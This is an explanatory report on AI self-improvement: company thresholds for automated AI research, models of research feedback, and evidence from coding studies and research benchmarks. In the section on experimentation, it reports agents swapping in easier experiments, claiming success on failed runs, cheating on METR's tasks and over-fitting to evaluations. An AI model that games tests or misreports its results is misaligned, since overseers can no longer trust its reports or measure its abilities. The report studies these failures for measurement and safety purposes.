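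Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. A year at double speed must match two normal years, which means 81-fold growth (9 × 9). If training compute still only triples, efficiency must grow 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3). Under Cotra's square-root rule, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes a ninefold labour uplift. She thinks the figure may be about tenfold after several months at the faster pace, because faster researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner.

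Anthropic has clarified this test twice since February 2026. Readers could take the February wording to mean that researchers got twice as much done, so in April Anthropic (2026) specified that the test refers to progress in aggregate capabilities. In July it added that constant or slowing progress would not count, even if it were still far faster than it would be without AI, because whatever is holding progress back might keep offsetting AI's contribution. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

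OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The Critical level is fully automated AI research. One sign of it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". Another is making a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remains the foundation of its approach.

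*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the fivefold test would trigger too late. At five times the 2024 pace, about three years of progress would take seven months. The post also objects that OpenAI doesn't define "generational improvement" or "several months". It proposes that OpenAI halt when an independent body finds that a model's 50% time horizon exceeds two months. A time horizon is easier to measure than a model generation, but it is a less direct measure of what the threshold is meant to detect.

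### Two hard cases

Most of these definitions measure ability. Cotra's test is one of them. It measures how much a company's progress would slow without its staff, so a fast company and a slow one could get the same result. Only Anthropic's doubling and OpenAI's fivefold test measure the actual pace of progress. None of the definitions measures feedback strength.

At the first company, which we can call Slowing, AI does all the research. When it takes over, the time needed to double algorithmic efficiency falls from 12 months to four. The supply of chips stays fixed and feedback strength is 0.7, so each doubling takes about 23% longer than the one before (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23). The first six doublings take 43 months. The seventh takes nearly 14 months, longer than a doubling took before automation.

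Progress could plausibly slow after full automation. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, it stalls at that point, and reaching superintelligence requires more compute. In the median case, if research taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20% longer than the last. Doublings got faster in 38% of simulations.

At the second company, Supervised, people approve every step and catch bad ideas that the AI would have pursued. Even so, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) raises research effort by 20%. With the other two factors taken from Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, the product is 1 × 0.20 × 6.5 = 1.3, so acceleration sustains itself. This can happen with a fixed number of reviewers if better models produce better proposals rather than more of them. If the number of proposals grew instead, the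 reviewers would eventually limit progress, and the acceleration would be a temporary growth spurt.

| Definition | Measures | Slowing | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Ability | Met | Not necessarily |
| Cotra's 25% test | Ability | Met | Not met |
| Anthropic: substitution for research staff | Ability | Met, if the cost is competitive | Not met |
| Anthropic: doubled progress | Speed | Not met, because progress is slowing | Met only once the pace has doubled or is about to |
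| OpenAI Critical: superhuman research scientist | Ability | Probably met | Not necessarily |
| OpenAI Critical: fivefold speed | Speed | Not met | Met only if the pace rises fivefold for months |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Feedback | No | Yes |

Reaching an ability milestone is therefore neither sufficient for self-sustaining acceleration, as Slowing shows, nor necessary for it, as Supervised shows. Under the July revision of Anthropic's policy, a company like the one in Slowing doesn't meet the speed test, but it still crosses the threshold because its AI could replace its research staff.

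The result for Supervised depends on the reviewers making a difference. If they approved almost everything, dismissing them would have little effect, and the company would pass Cotra's test even though reviewers still signed off on its work.

Measuring speed doesn't solve the problem either. Supervised might accelerate for years before meeting either company's speed test if its feedback strength were only slightly above one. A company can also double its pace partly because its supply of chips is growing fast. Anthropic's requirement that the trend point to further acceleration is closest to the feedback condition, but it does not hold chips and staff constant.

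### Why companies use milestones anyway

A safety policy needs a trigger that people can recognise in time. OpenAI calls the superhuman research scientist a leading indicator and the fivefold speed-up a lagging one. A company can test a new model's research skills before putting it to work, but it can measure several months of faster progress only after they have happened.

Both companies also attach actions to their milestones. OpenAI requires stronger security controls at the High level and will halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for problems. It has also committed to delaying development as needed if it has crossed the threshold, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. The delay would last until Anthropic can make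 a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

Such precautions make sense even at Slowing, where algorithmic efficiency rises 64-fold in the first 43 months, compared with about 12-fold at the old rate. Those months could matter more than the later slowdown to people trying to keep control of the technology.

These milestones are still hard to check, though easier than feedback strength. No company is going to dismiss its researchers to test whether AI could replace them. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its threshold, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. The milestones are useful as warnings if companies set them early enough, but they are much weaker as evidence that acceleration has become self-sustaining.

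### How the dates move

Cotra warns that when someone expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple their median forecast. Her rough guesses in that post are that AI will reach adequacy in AI research within the next couple of years, parity a couple of years later, and supremacy within one more. The wait for "automated AI research" could thus be about two years or about five, depending on which milestone the term refers to.

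A 2023 survey of AI academics, cited by the AI Futures Project, gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every possible task and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable, a much wider gap. The first milestone seems to imply the second, so the wording of the question must have strongly affected the answers.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts from December 2025 show that the predicted date depends on both the milestone and the model. With forecaster Eli Lifland's settings, the median date for an Automated Coder was late 2030. AI 2027 had used a stricter milestone, the "superhuman coder", which matches a company where every coder is as good as the best one, works 30 times faster and has 30 copies. With the same settings, the date for that milestone was December 2031, about a year later. The older model behind AI 2027 had given January 2027 for the superhuman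 coder, so changing the model moved the date by almost five years. The largest reason was a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated.

Lifland's personal forecast for the Automated Coder was mid-2032, later than the model's, to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085. Lifland also gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year, and a 60% chance that it would follow within three years.

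These forecasts predate METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Cotra wrote in November 2026 that, on a naive reading, the finding points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers, including the AI 2027 team, had projected. If the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

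## Superhuman coding

The argument that superhuman coding would make self-improvement self-sustaining has four premises:

1. Implementation takes up much of researchers' time.
2. AI can do all of it faster and more cheaply than people can.
3. Researchers put the time they save into more or better experiments.
4. Progress then speeds up enough to give AI the abilities it still lacks.

The evidence for the first premise is thin. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, assumes that coding took up half of researchers' time before AI, roughly the median of the figures people called reasonable when Kwa asked them. A sceptic can object that the real research happens in the other half, which includes thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. Against this, Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, as Ball also observes, and that much of this incremental work is implementation. But this claim about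 the kind of work researchers do doesn't show how many hours they spend coding.

The second premise is harder to defend for the software behind large training runs than for routine code. A mistake in that software can waste weeks of chip time, so people will want to check it however quickly AI writes it. AI can do some of the checking, but it also misses bugs. Anthropic estimates that if Claude had reviewed every change to the company's code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs that engineers missed and that later caused incidents on claude.ai.

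Even if coding comes to take almost no effort, researchers may not use the spare time well. METR (2026) uses the term "Cadillac task" for low-value work that people take on only because AI has made it easy. More experiments also need more chips. But easier coding makes it worth trying experiments that used to need too much engineering. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, adds that a lot of current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research. Very fast engineers with mediocre taste would therefore speed up progress considerably.

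The fourth premise is the hardest to defend, because faster engineering does not obviously give AI better judgement. According to the Redwood post, AI's taste and judgement are improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to work as an agent. Anthropic suggests that AI may learn research taste as it learned to explain jokes, after a period of failure. It also argues that progress would compound even if Claude never acquired good taste, since each researcher could direct far more work. Whether this progress could sustain itself depends on how much each improvement in coding adds to the next, and there is reason to expect those gains to shrink.

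### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, holds that the rest of a job limits what you can gain by speeding up one part of it. Suppose a researcher works 50 hours a week and spends 20 of them, or 40%, on coding. If coding becomes instant, the same work takes 30 hours, and research goes 50/30 = 1.67 times faster. If coding takes 80% of the time, only 10 hours of work remain, and research goes five times faster. The general formula is

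speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/g)

where s is the share of time that coding used to take and g is how many times faster coding has become.

| Coding's share of research time | Coding twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5 |

At a 40% share, a tenfold improvement in coding already delivers most of the benefit, and perfecting it adds little.

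When coding gets 1% faster, research speeds up in proportion to the share of time that coding still takes. If that share is half, the first 1% speeds up research by 0.5%. Once coding is ten times faster, it takes up only 9% of research time, and a further 1% speeds up research by just 0.09%. If Amdahl's law holds strictly, coding contributes less and less to feedback as it improves, and acceleration from coding alone is temporary.

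### Changing the mix of work

Amdahl's law assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of tasks. METR gives an example of what can happen when that mix changes. An engineer divides an eight-hour day between documents, which take one hour each, and code changes, which take five. The value of the day's work is the square root of documents × changes, so neither is worth much without the other. The engineer does best by spending four hours on each type of work, which produces 4 documents and 0.8 of a code change.

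AI then cuts the time for a code change to one hour. The old day's work now takes 4.8 hours instead of 8, a 67% speedup, as Amdahl's law predicts. But the engineer can use the full 8 hours to produce 4 documents and 4 changes, which raises the value of the day's work by 124%. Under Amdahl's law, the gain would be only 100% if coding were instant.

The ceiling disappears because extra code can partly replace other work. A researcher might test ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one is best. In METR's example, the gain in value is the square root of the coding speed-up, so coding a hundred times faster would make the engineer ten times as productive. There would still be a ceiling if documents and changes were useful only in a fixed ratio.

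The same example shows how people can overestimate AI's help. The true gain in value is a little over twofold, but productivity seems to have tripled because the engineer's new output would have taken 24 hours without AI. That comparison overstates the gain because nobody would have chosen to do that much coding by hand.

### Trials and surveys

METR (2026) revisits a randomised trial that it ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet Kwa notes that the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. The trial is weak evidence about newer models, but it remains a reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up.

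METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The returning developers finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits in 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once and had trouble saying how long each task took. METR is redesigning the study.

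Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI helped them. The median estimates were a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work, depending on how the question was worded. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates of value than any other group. Seven respondents put the gain in value at tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and is confident that both were exaggerating.

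Anthropic staff reported a 50% productivity gain in a 2025 survey and a fourfold gain in a March 2026 poll. The later poll asked about projects that people would have worked on regardless, which should have excluded most Cadillac tasks, but respondents could still overestimate AI's effect on those projects. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, on a straightforward reading, the fourfold claim means Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI and having technical staff who put in four hours of work for every hour they do now.

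### Very large tasks that are easy to check

By early 2026, AI agents could do some software projects that would take a person months or years. The first Redwood post describes trials on two projects, each of which would take people 3 to 30 years of work in total. With an hour or two's worth of written guidance and occasional reminders, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. On one project, they matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects but fell short in others. Their code was low quality, and they tended to stop before trying the harder improvements.

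Agents do well on such projects because they can write a set of tests first and then repeatedly revise the program based on the results. A bad decision does little damage if the tests expose it. Redwood Research estimates that on 1 March 2026, publicly available models had a 50% time horizon of somewhere between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. This is about 20 times their horizon on METR's standard tasks. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, their horizon is a third to half as long as on METR's.

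Little AI research is this easy to check. The exceptions include writing a fast version of an exactly specified experiment and building a well-specified internal tool. Most experiments need expensive training runs or good judgement to show whether they worked. The Redwood author also had agents try to improve a piece of AI research that was already well optimised. The agents made as much progress as a strong professional would make in between a few days and a little over a week. They were held back mostly by a shortage of good ideas and poor choices about which ones to pursue.

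The post therefore predicts that AI that excels at easily checked tasks would moderately speed up AI companies, but that something else would soon limit them. It adds that if AI could do such tasks a trillion times more cheaply and quickly than people, progress would probably accelerate massively by some new route, such as vast numbers of very small experiments. The author also nearly doubled an earlier estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, to just under 30%.

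### Code at Anthropic

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the production code merged at Anthropic. Company leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. However, the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of productivity. According to a guess in another Redwood Research post, engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI lets people generate a lot of very low-value code.

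The number of lines merged per engineer is more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and there are several reasons to agree:

- AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, although the range of uncertainty ran from 1.2 to 2.6.
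- Some of the code barely matters. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR redo a project's entire statistical method for the sake of one sanity check.
- Even useful code can be worth less than the effort it would once have taken. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but nobody was going to spend four years on it.

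Kwa argues that researchers at Anthropic have nevertheless probably become more than twice as productive. If code and other work were useful only in a fixed ratio, and coding took half of researchers' time before AI, then output of code could at most double. It rose eightfold, so researchers must be able to substitute code for other work to some extent, provided that the new lines are comparable to the old. The square-root formula from METR's example gives a gain of √8, or 2.83. By a mathematical coincidence, the answer hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute than that formula assumes:

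| Substitution between code and other work | Implied coding speed-up | Time still spent coding | Gain per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor (elasticity 0.5) | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderate (1) | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| Good (2) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

Anthropic could measure how its researchers spend their time to find out which row is closest. Kwa's result depends more on the quality of the new code. If we correct for longer code and assume that AI helps less with high-stakes programming, the gain falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa settles on about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions. The estimate also depends on a guess that coding took half of researchers' time. If coding took 40%, the uncorrected gain would be 2.3.

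Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had AI models estimate how long each merged change would have taken without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by this measure on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. On three-quarters of days, the total was under 12 hours. Epoch regards these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, although they don't include any work the same people did on OpenAI's private code.

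### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Automated tests can pass code that a project would not want. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a common test of fixing real bugs. According to the summary in METR's *Notes*, maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests. The maintainers were strict, accepting only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had merged.

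Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built maintainers' standards into its benchmark *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). It recruited more than 20 leading open-source developers, who drew on projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. The requests are informal, and the AI has to work out unstated requirements from the existing code. For example, if a request mentions a bug that also exists in a related part of the program, a thorough agent fixes it in both places. A solution earns points for each criterion it meets but scores zero if it fails any essential one, so the final score is not the percentage of changes that maintainers would accept.

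When Cognition released FrontierCode in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 49.1% in November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had scored 32.4%. Claude writes more than 80% of the code at Anthropic, but engineers there can reject a poor attempt, explain what is wrong and merge a later version. FrontierCode measures how well a model does without that help, which is closer to what an Automated Coder would need.

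### How much coding adds to the feedback

Coding is almost completely automated, but AI has not yet gained the remaining abilities. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers and had not crossed the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration. This only partly tests the argument, because AI is not yet superhuman at coding either. It writes nearly all the code, but people still direct, review and correct its work.

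Kwa's estimate allows a rough calculation of how much coding has contributed to feedback so far. If the 2.5-fold gain came over the same 16 ECI points that Cunningham and colleagues used in their calibration, the gain per point is ln 2.5 ÷ 16 = 0.057, or about 6%. Multiplying the three factors then gives 1 × 0.057 × 6.5 = 0.37, but self-sustaining acceleration requires a product above one. Even with the highest return to research considered earlier, 2.1, the product is only 0.78. These figures overstate coding's contribution, because labour is only one part of research effort.

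The calibration requires research effort to rise almost twelvefold. Under the square-root formula, that would have taken about 140 times as much useful code, whereas Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in lines of code.

The recent effect could be stronger than the average, however. Lines merged per engineer were 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after that. If most of this growth is useful code, each new model may now add considerably more than 6% per point. For that to continue, researchers would have to keep finding valuable uses for code as it gets easier to produce. So far, the evidence supports the second premise for most everyday programming, partly supports the third and does not support the fourth. Superhuman coding looks more like a large boost to research than a capability that would be enough by itself to make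 self-improvement self-sustaining.

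## Designing, running and debugging experiments without supervision

No matter how fast AI writes code, someone still has to make sure that each experiment is sound. An AI system capable of autonomous experimentation would do this too when given an idea, and researchers could use its results without redoing the work.

Running experiments without supervision takes more than coding, because a program can run perfectly and still produce an invalid experiment, but less than research taste, because someone else has already chosen the question. In practice, experimentation and taste are hard to separate. An agent told to make a model train faster has to think of its own ways to do it. Most benchmarks of machine-learning research set tasks like this, so a low score can come from poor ideas as well as poor experiments.

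### How an experiment goes wrong

Suppose an agent is testing whether a language model learns more when the hardest text comes near the end of training. It tries ten learning rates (how large a correction the model makes after each error) with the new ordering and keeps the best one. For comparison, it trains a model on the old ordering with last year's settings. The new ordering comes out 4% ahead. No software test would fail, but the comparison is confounded because the extra tuning might explain the whole 4%.

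A silent bug can do the same damage. For example, the sorting program might drop garbled documents without a warning because it cannot rate them. The new model would then do better than the old one because it trained on cleaner text, not because of the order of the text.

Noise is harder to avoid. Two runs of an identical recipe give slightly different results because training involves random choices. If results vary with a standard deviation of 1% and the agent tries 20 changes that make no difference, the best of them will look almost 1.9% better than it is, on average. Running every variant eight times reduces this error to about 0.7% but takes eight times the compute. Rerunning only the best variant and ignoring its first score takes less.

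The agent can also stop a run too soon. Halfway through training, a model that gets the hardest text last has seen mostly easy text, so it will probably look worse than the model it is being compared with. An agent that stops the run at that point to save compute may throw away a good idea. The other mistakes do more harm, because bad ideas then go on to larger tests and perhaps into the next model.

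### Four attempts to write a paper

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to turn an idea into a finished machine-learning paper with as little human help as possible. Six agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed ideas, planned experiments, judged the results and outlined the paper. Anthropic's Claude Code ran the experiments and wrote the text.

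Three of the four attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper on why one method of detecting jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) does not work reliably. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted it along with 47 others out of 254 valid submissions. Trehan and Chopra saw six kinds of failure again and again:

- Agents fell back on whatever was common in their training data. Told to search for the newest version of a library, one skipped the search and installed an old version.
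- When an experiment was slow or difficult, they replaced it with an easier one. One run hit its time limits after 1% of the training steps, and the agent rewrote the program around a simpler, more familiar method. The new program no longer tested the original idea.
- In long sessions they forgot earlier decisions and made up new settings instead of looking at the plan.
- They announced success when the experiment had plainly failed, partly because they judged it from their own summary reports and not from the raw logs.
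- They lacked the practical knowledge that published papers leave out. Agents went ahead with one comparison even though their baseline scored 95% below established results.
- They overlooked basic flaws in design, such as drawing conclusions from a single random seed, which means a single run.

People were also more involved than one would expect from the word "autonomous". They settled on the four ideas after asking the researchers who wrote the source papers for advice, stopped most of the failing experiments and toned down the claims in the draft. Even in the successful attempt, some degenerate output went unflagged until a person stepped in.

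Four ideas, each implemented once, are too few to show how common these failures are. The coding agents ran on Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, which are now several generations old. The list is still a useful guide to what a more capable system would have to get right, and later tests show progress on some of the items.

### Comparing agents with research engineers

The usual way to measure this ability is to give agents and people the same task and score both. OpenAI's MLE-bench (2024) uses competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. METR's RE-Bench (2024) consists of open-ended research-engineering problems, and in PaperBench (2025), agents try to reproduce published papers. In a July 2026 note on measuring agents, METR reports that agents in both RE-Bench and PaperBench did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones,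 because the agents' progress slowed sooner.

MLE-bench became outdated quickly, and OpenAI has replaced the tasks that no longer distinguished between models. MLE-Bench Revised has 72 problems and ranks each solution against a reference set of strong solutions that AI produced using extra computation. Its scores therefore no longer compare models with people. Even the revised version is closer to saturation than the original.

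Kaggle competitions also cover only part of the research loop. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li et al., 2026) points out that competitors win them by preparing data well and combining several models, and rarely change the learning algorithm. A winning entry therefore contributes nothing to the next training run.

METR says that most benchmarks testing whether agents can improve training algorithms report no human score, or only what people achieved in eight or 40 hours, and that the problems are often simple ones where easy gains remain. An agent could beat eight hours of human work on such a problem and still be unable to improve software that experts have been working on for years.

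Some companies survey their own staff instead. According to METR, 4 of 18 respondents in a survey for the Claude Mythos Preview system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher if engineers spent three months improving the software around it. METR considers such answers useful but hard to turn into a measure of how much AI speeds up research.

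### OpenAI's self-improvement tests

OpenAI tests its models on tasks modelled on its own research and combines the results into a score it calls the RSI Index. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese-language overview of the field, gives scores of 41.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the next family. According to the overview, OpenAI has not disclosed the full set of tasks, their weights or the formula. The 57.9% is therefore not a pass rate or a measure of progress towards recursive self-improvement. The evaluation company Vals AI publishes a separate measure, the *Vals RSI Index*, which compares models' research with published, human and frontier-model results.

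OpenAI says more about the individual tests than about the index:

| Test | What the agent has to do | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|---|
| Internal research debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments | GPT-6 Astra scored 78% |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level programs for OpenAI's own chips | Strong results from both Sol and Astra |
| NanoGPT | Cut the time needed to train a small language model on one chip | Astra beat Sol, but only on a small training setup |
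| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an open model on a chosen benchmark within five hours | Sol often fell back on a narrow set of strategies |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve Kaggle-style problems | The test is closer to saturation than the original |

The debugging test is the closest to unsupervised research, because the bugs are real and took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 78.05%, which would be 32 of the 41 bugs. This is below the score OpenAI treats as a sign of its High level for self-improvement. The test may also be easier than real research in one respect, because the agent knows there is a bug, whereas a researcher with a silent bug has a plausible result and no reason to look. Six extra tasks come closer to that situation by requiring the agent to rediscover misbehaving models or faulty training environments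 without being told what to look for.

Post-training turns a model trained on raw text into a useful assistant. On the post-training task, OpenAI found that Sol and Terra, a smaller model in the same family, were better than GPT-5.5 at choosing training data and running experiments on time, but could not reliably design a full training recipe for different models and goals. With more time to reason, models sometimes optimised so narrowly for the evaluation that their results got worse.

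OpenAI also reported that Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly underspecified prompt. The Decoder reports that the instructions covered the training settings, the choice of chips, the launch scripts and checks on the run. Kathy Shi, a researcher at OpenAI, said that this was previously work for "a team of senior researchers". The example is good evidence that an agent can complete a long procedure, but weaker evidence about whether Sol could find a better one. Companies also choose their best examples for launches. METR judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this judgment on other evaluations and on incident reports from OpenAI, because Sol cheated too often on METR's usual tasks for the results to mean much.

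### Do agents change how a model learns?

An agent can improve a training run by running it longer or adjusting the learning rate. It can also change the learning algorithm itself, for example the measure of error that training minimizes or the rule for updating the model. Chi and colleagues argue that self-improvement must come mainly from changes to the algorithm, because every later training run can reuse them.

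Chi and colleagues built AI4AI-Bench to see which kind of change AI agents make. Each of its ten tasks starts from a working research project, such as training a model by rewarding good behaviour or shrinking a model by deleting some of its internal numbers. The agent gets four hours on one Nvidia B300 chip to improve the project's algorithm and can check its progress on a proxy test that needs little compute. The researchers then discard everything except the code, run it from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the result on a test the agent could not use.

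A score of 0.1 means that the new code does as well as the original, and 1 is the best value the measure allows. Six systems, most of them run at several levels of reasoning effort (how much a model thinks before it acts), averaged 0.166. The averages by system were:

| System | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.250 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.191 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.174 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.145 |
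| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.135 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.117 |

In 124 of 290 attempts, the agent did worse than the code it was given, though in many cases only slightly. The averages are low partly because, on some tasks, a score of 1 would require predicting text with complete certainty, which no algorithm can do. Chi and colleagues have no human scores, so we can't tell from the benchmark whether a good research engineer would do better in the same four hours.

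Chi and colleagues had a language model classify 263 of the agents' submissions by what the agent had changed. In 141 of them, the agent changed only such things as the length of training, the settings or which saved version to keep. In the other 122, it changed how the model learns, and these submissions scored 0.226 on average, against 0.126 for the rest. Part of this gap arises because stronger systems changed the algorithm more often, so it does not measure the benefit of doing so.

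Raising reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the share of submissions that changed the learning process from 8% to 64%, and the average score from 0.094 to 0.196. Agents at higher effort also ran more tests and were more likely to submit working code.

Some of the best submissions show experimental skill. One task starts from 72 versions of an image-recognition model and asks for the best way to average them. An agent first built a test setup that could score a new combination in 0.38 seconds instead of about 190, then used it to rank five methods. On the model-shrinking task, one agent's first attempt gave an absurdly bad result. The agent traced this to a bug that made the pruning step read data from the wrong layer of the network, and went on to get a good score. A bug that slightly improved the result would have been harder to catch, because the result would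 not have looked obviously wrong.

The largest gains came from a method that would be of little use to a company training its next language model. On a puzzle-solving task where the original code solved 17% of puzzles, several agents reached 100% by replacing learning from rewards with imitation. They generated puzzles, labelled every step with the best move and trained the model to copy it. This is sensible, but it works only where a program can already find the best move. Excluding that task, the submissions that changed the learning process averaged 0.182, compared with 0.128 for the others.

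### Progress per dollar

None of these tests shows whether a company would get more for its money from agents or from people. METR's July note proposes the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person would make the same progress on a problem. Suppose people improve a program by 1% for every $2,500 of their time. An agent improves it quickly at first, then slows down, and reaches 1.2% after spending $3,000. A person would also reach 1.2% for $3,000, so that is the agent's expenditure horizon. The agent is the better buy only for budgets below that amount.

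METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two. Two of the most prolific contestants told METR that six of their improvements, worth 9.8% in total, had taken around 140 hours. METR combined this with a language model's estimates for the other entries, and estimated that people spent roughly 16 hours per 1% improvement, or $2,500 at $150 an hour.

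METR then had six models try to speed up the record training run from March 2026, which took 85.56 seconds. Each model could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had 32 chips for experiments. METR reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times and found that the gains reported by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were all noise. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, which METR equates to one or two human contributions.

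The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas from these two models, but those ideas account for only 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer particularly liked GPT-5.5's new way of feeding data to the chips, which it found by studying the timings in its own logs. One rejected idea was to stop updating part of the network once the model was very close to the contest's target. The maintainer thought the underlying technique was quite reasonable, but that this version was too brittle and too closely fitted to that exact target. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced around 650 variants, most of them small rearrangements of the same few settings.

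The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR thinks the true human cost could be well above its estimate, which leaves out the earlier research that contestants drew on. A higher human cost would make the agents look better by comparison. METR's setup was also wasteful, with experiments making up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, but METR doubts a cheaper one would have produced much larger speed-ups. The agents also worked alone, and people using the same models might have got much further.

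Running an agent more times may not make up for its short horizon. Even if $1,000 spent on an agent achieves more than $1,000 spent on a person, ten such runs may not achieve ten times as much. METR compares research to picking apples. An agent can reach only the lower branches, and once it has stripped them, a second agent of the same kind finds little left. People pick more slowly but reach higher. On this view, a company could run thousands of copies of today's agents and soon get almost nothing from the last thousand, because further progress would require agents that can solve harder problems.

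Agents may eventually keep pace with people at any budget, and the expenditure horizon would then no longer exist. METR notes that if this were true across all of frontier AI research, it would count as full automation under many definitions.

The contest also provides a rare measurement of how quickly ideas get harder to find. As training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, each 1% gain kept taking about the same human effort. In Jones's model, this means β is roughly zero and the direct effect of existing ideas on new ones is roughly one. Even slight help from AI would then push feedback strength above one. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range, and its estimates of human effort are very rough. NanoGPT is also tiny compared with a frontier model, so the result is a reason to measure β elsewhere rather than evidence that acceleration is already self-sustaining.

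### Would it close the loop?

The case for autonomous experimentation as the decisive ability is that researchers have limited attention and can supervise only so many agents and check only so many results. If agents' results were trustworthy, people would just supply ideas and read the answers. The number of experiments would then depend only on the supply of chips, and a better model would immediately improve all of them.

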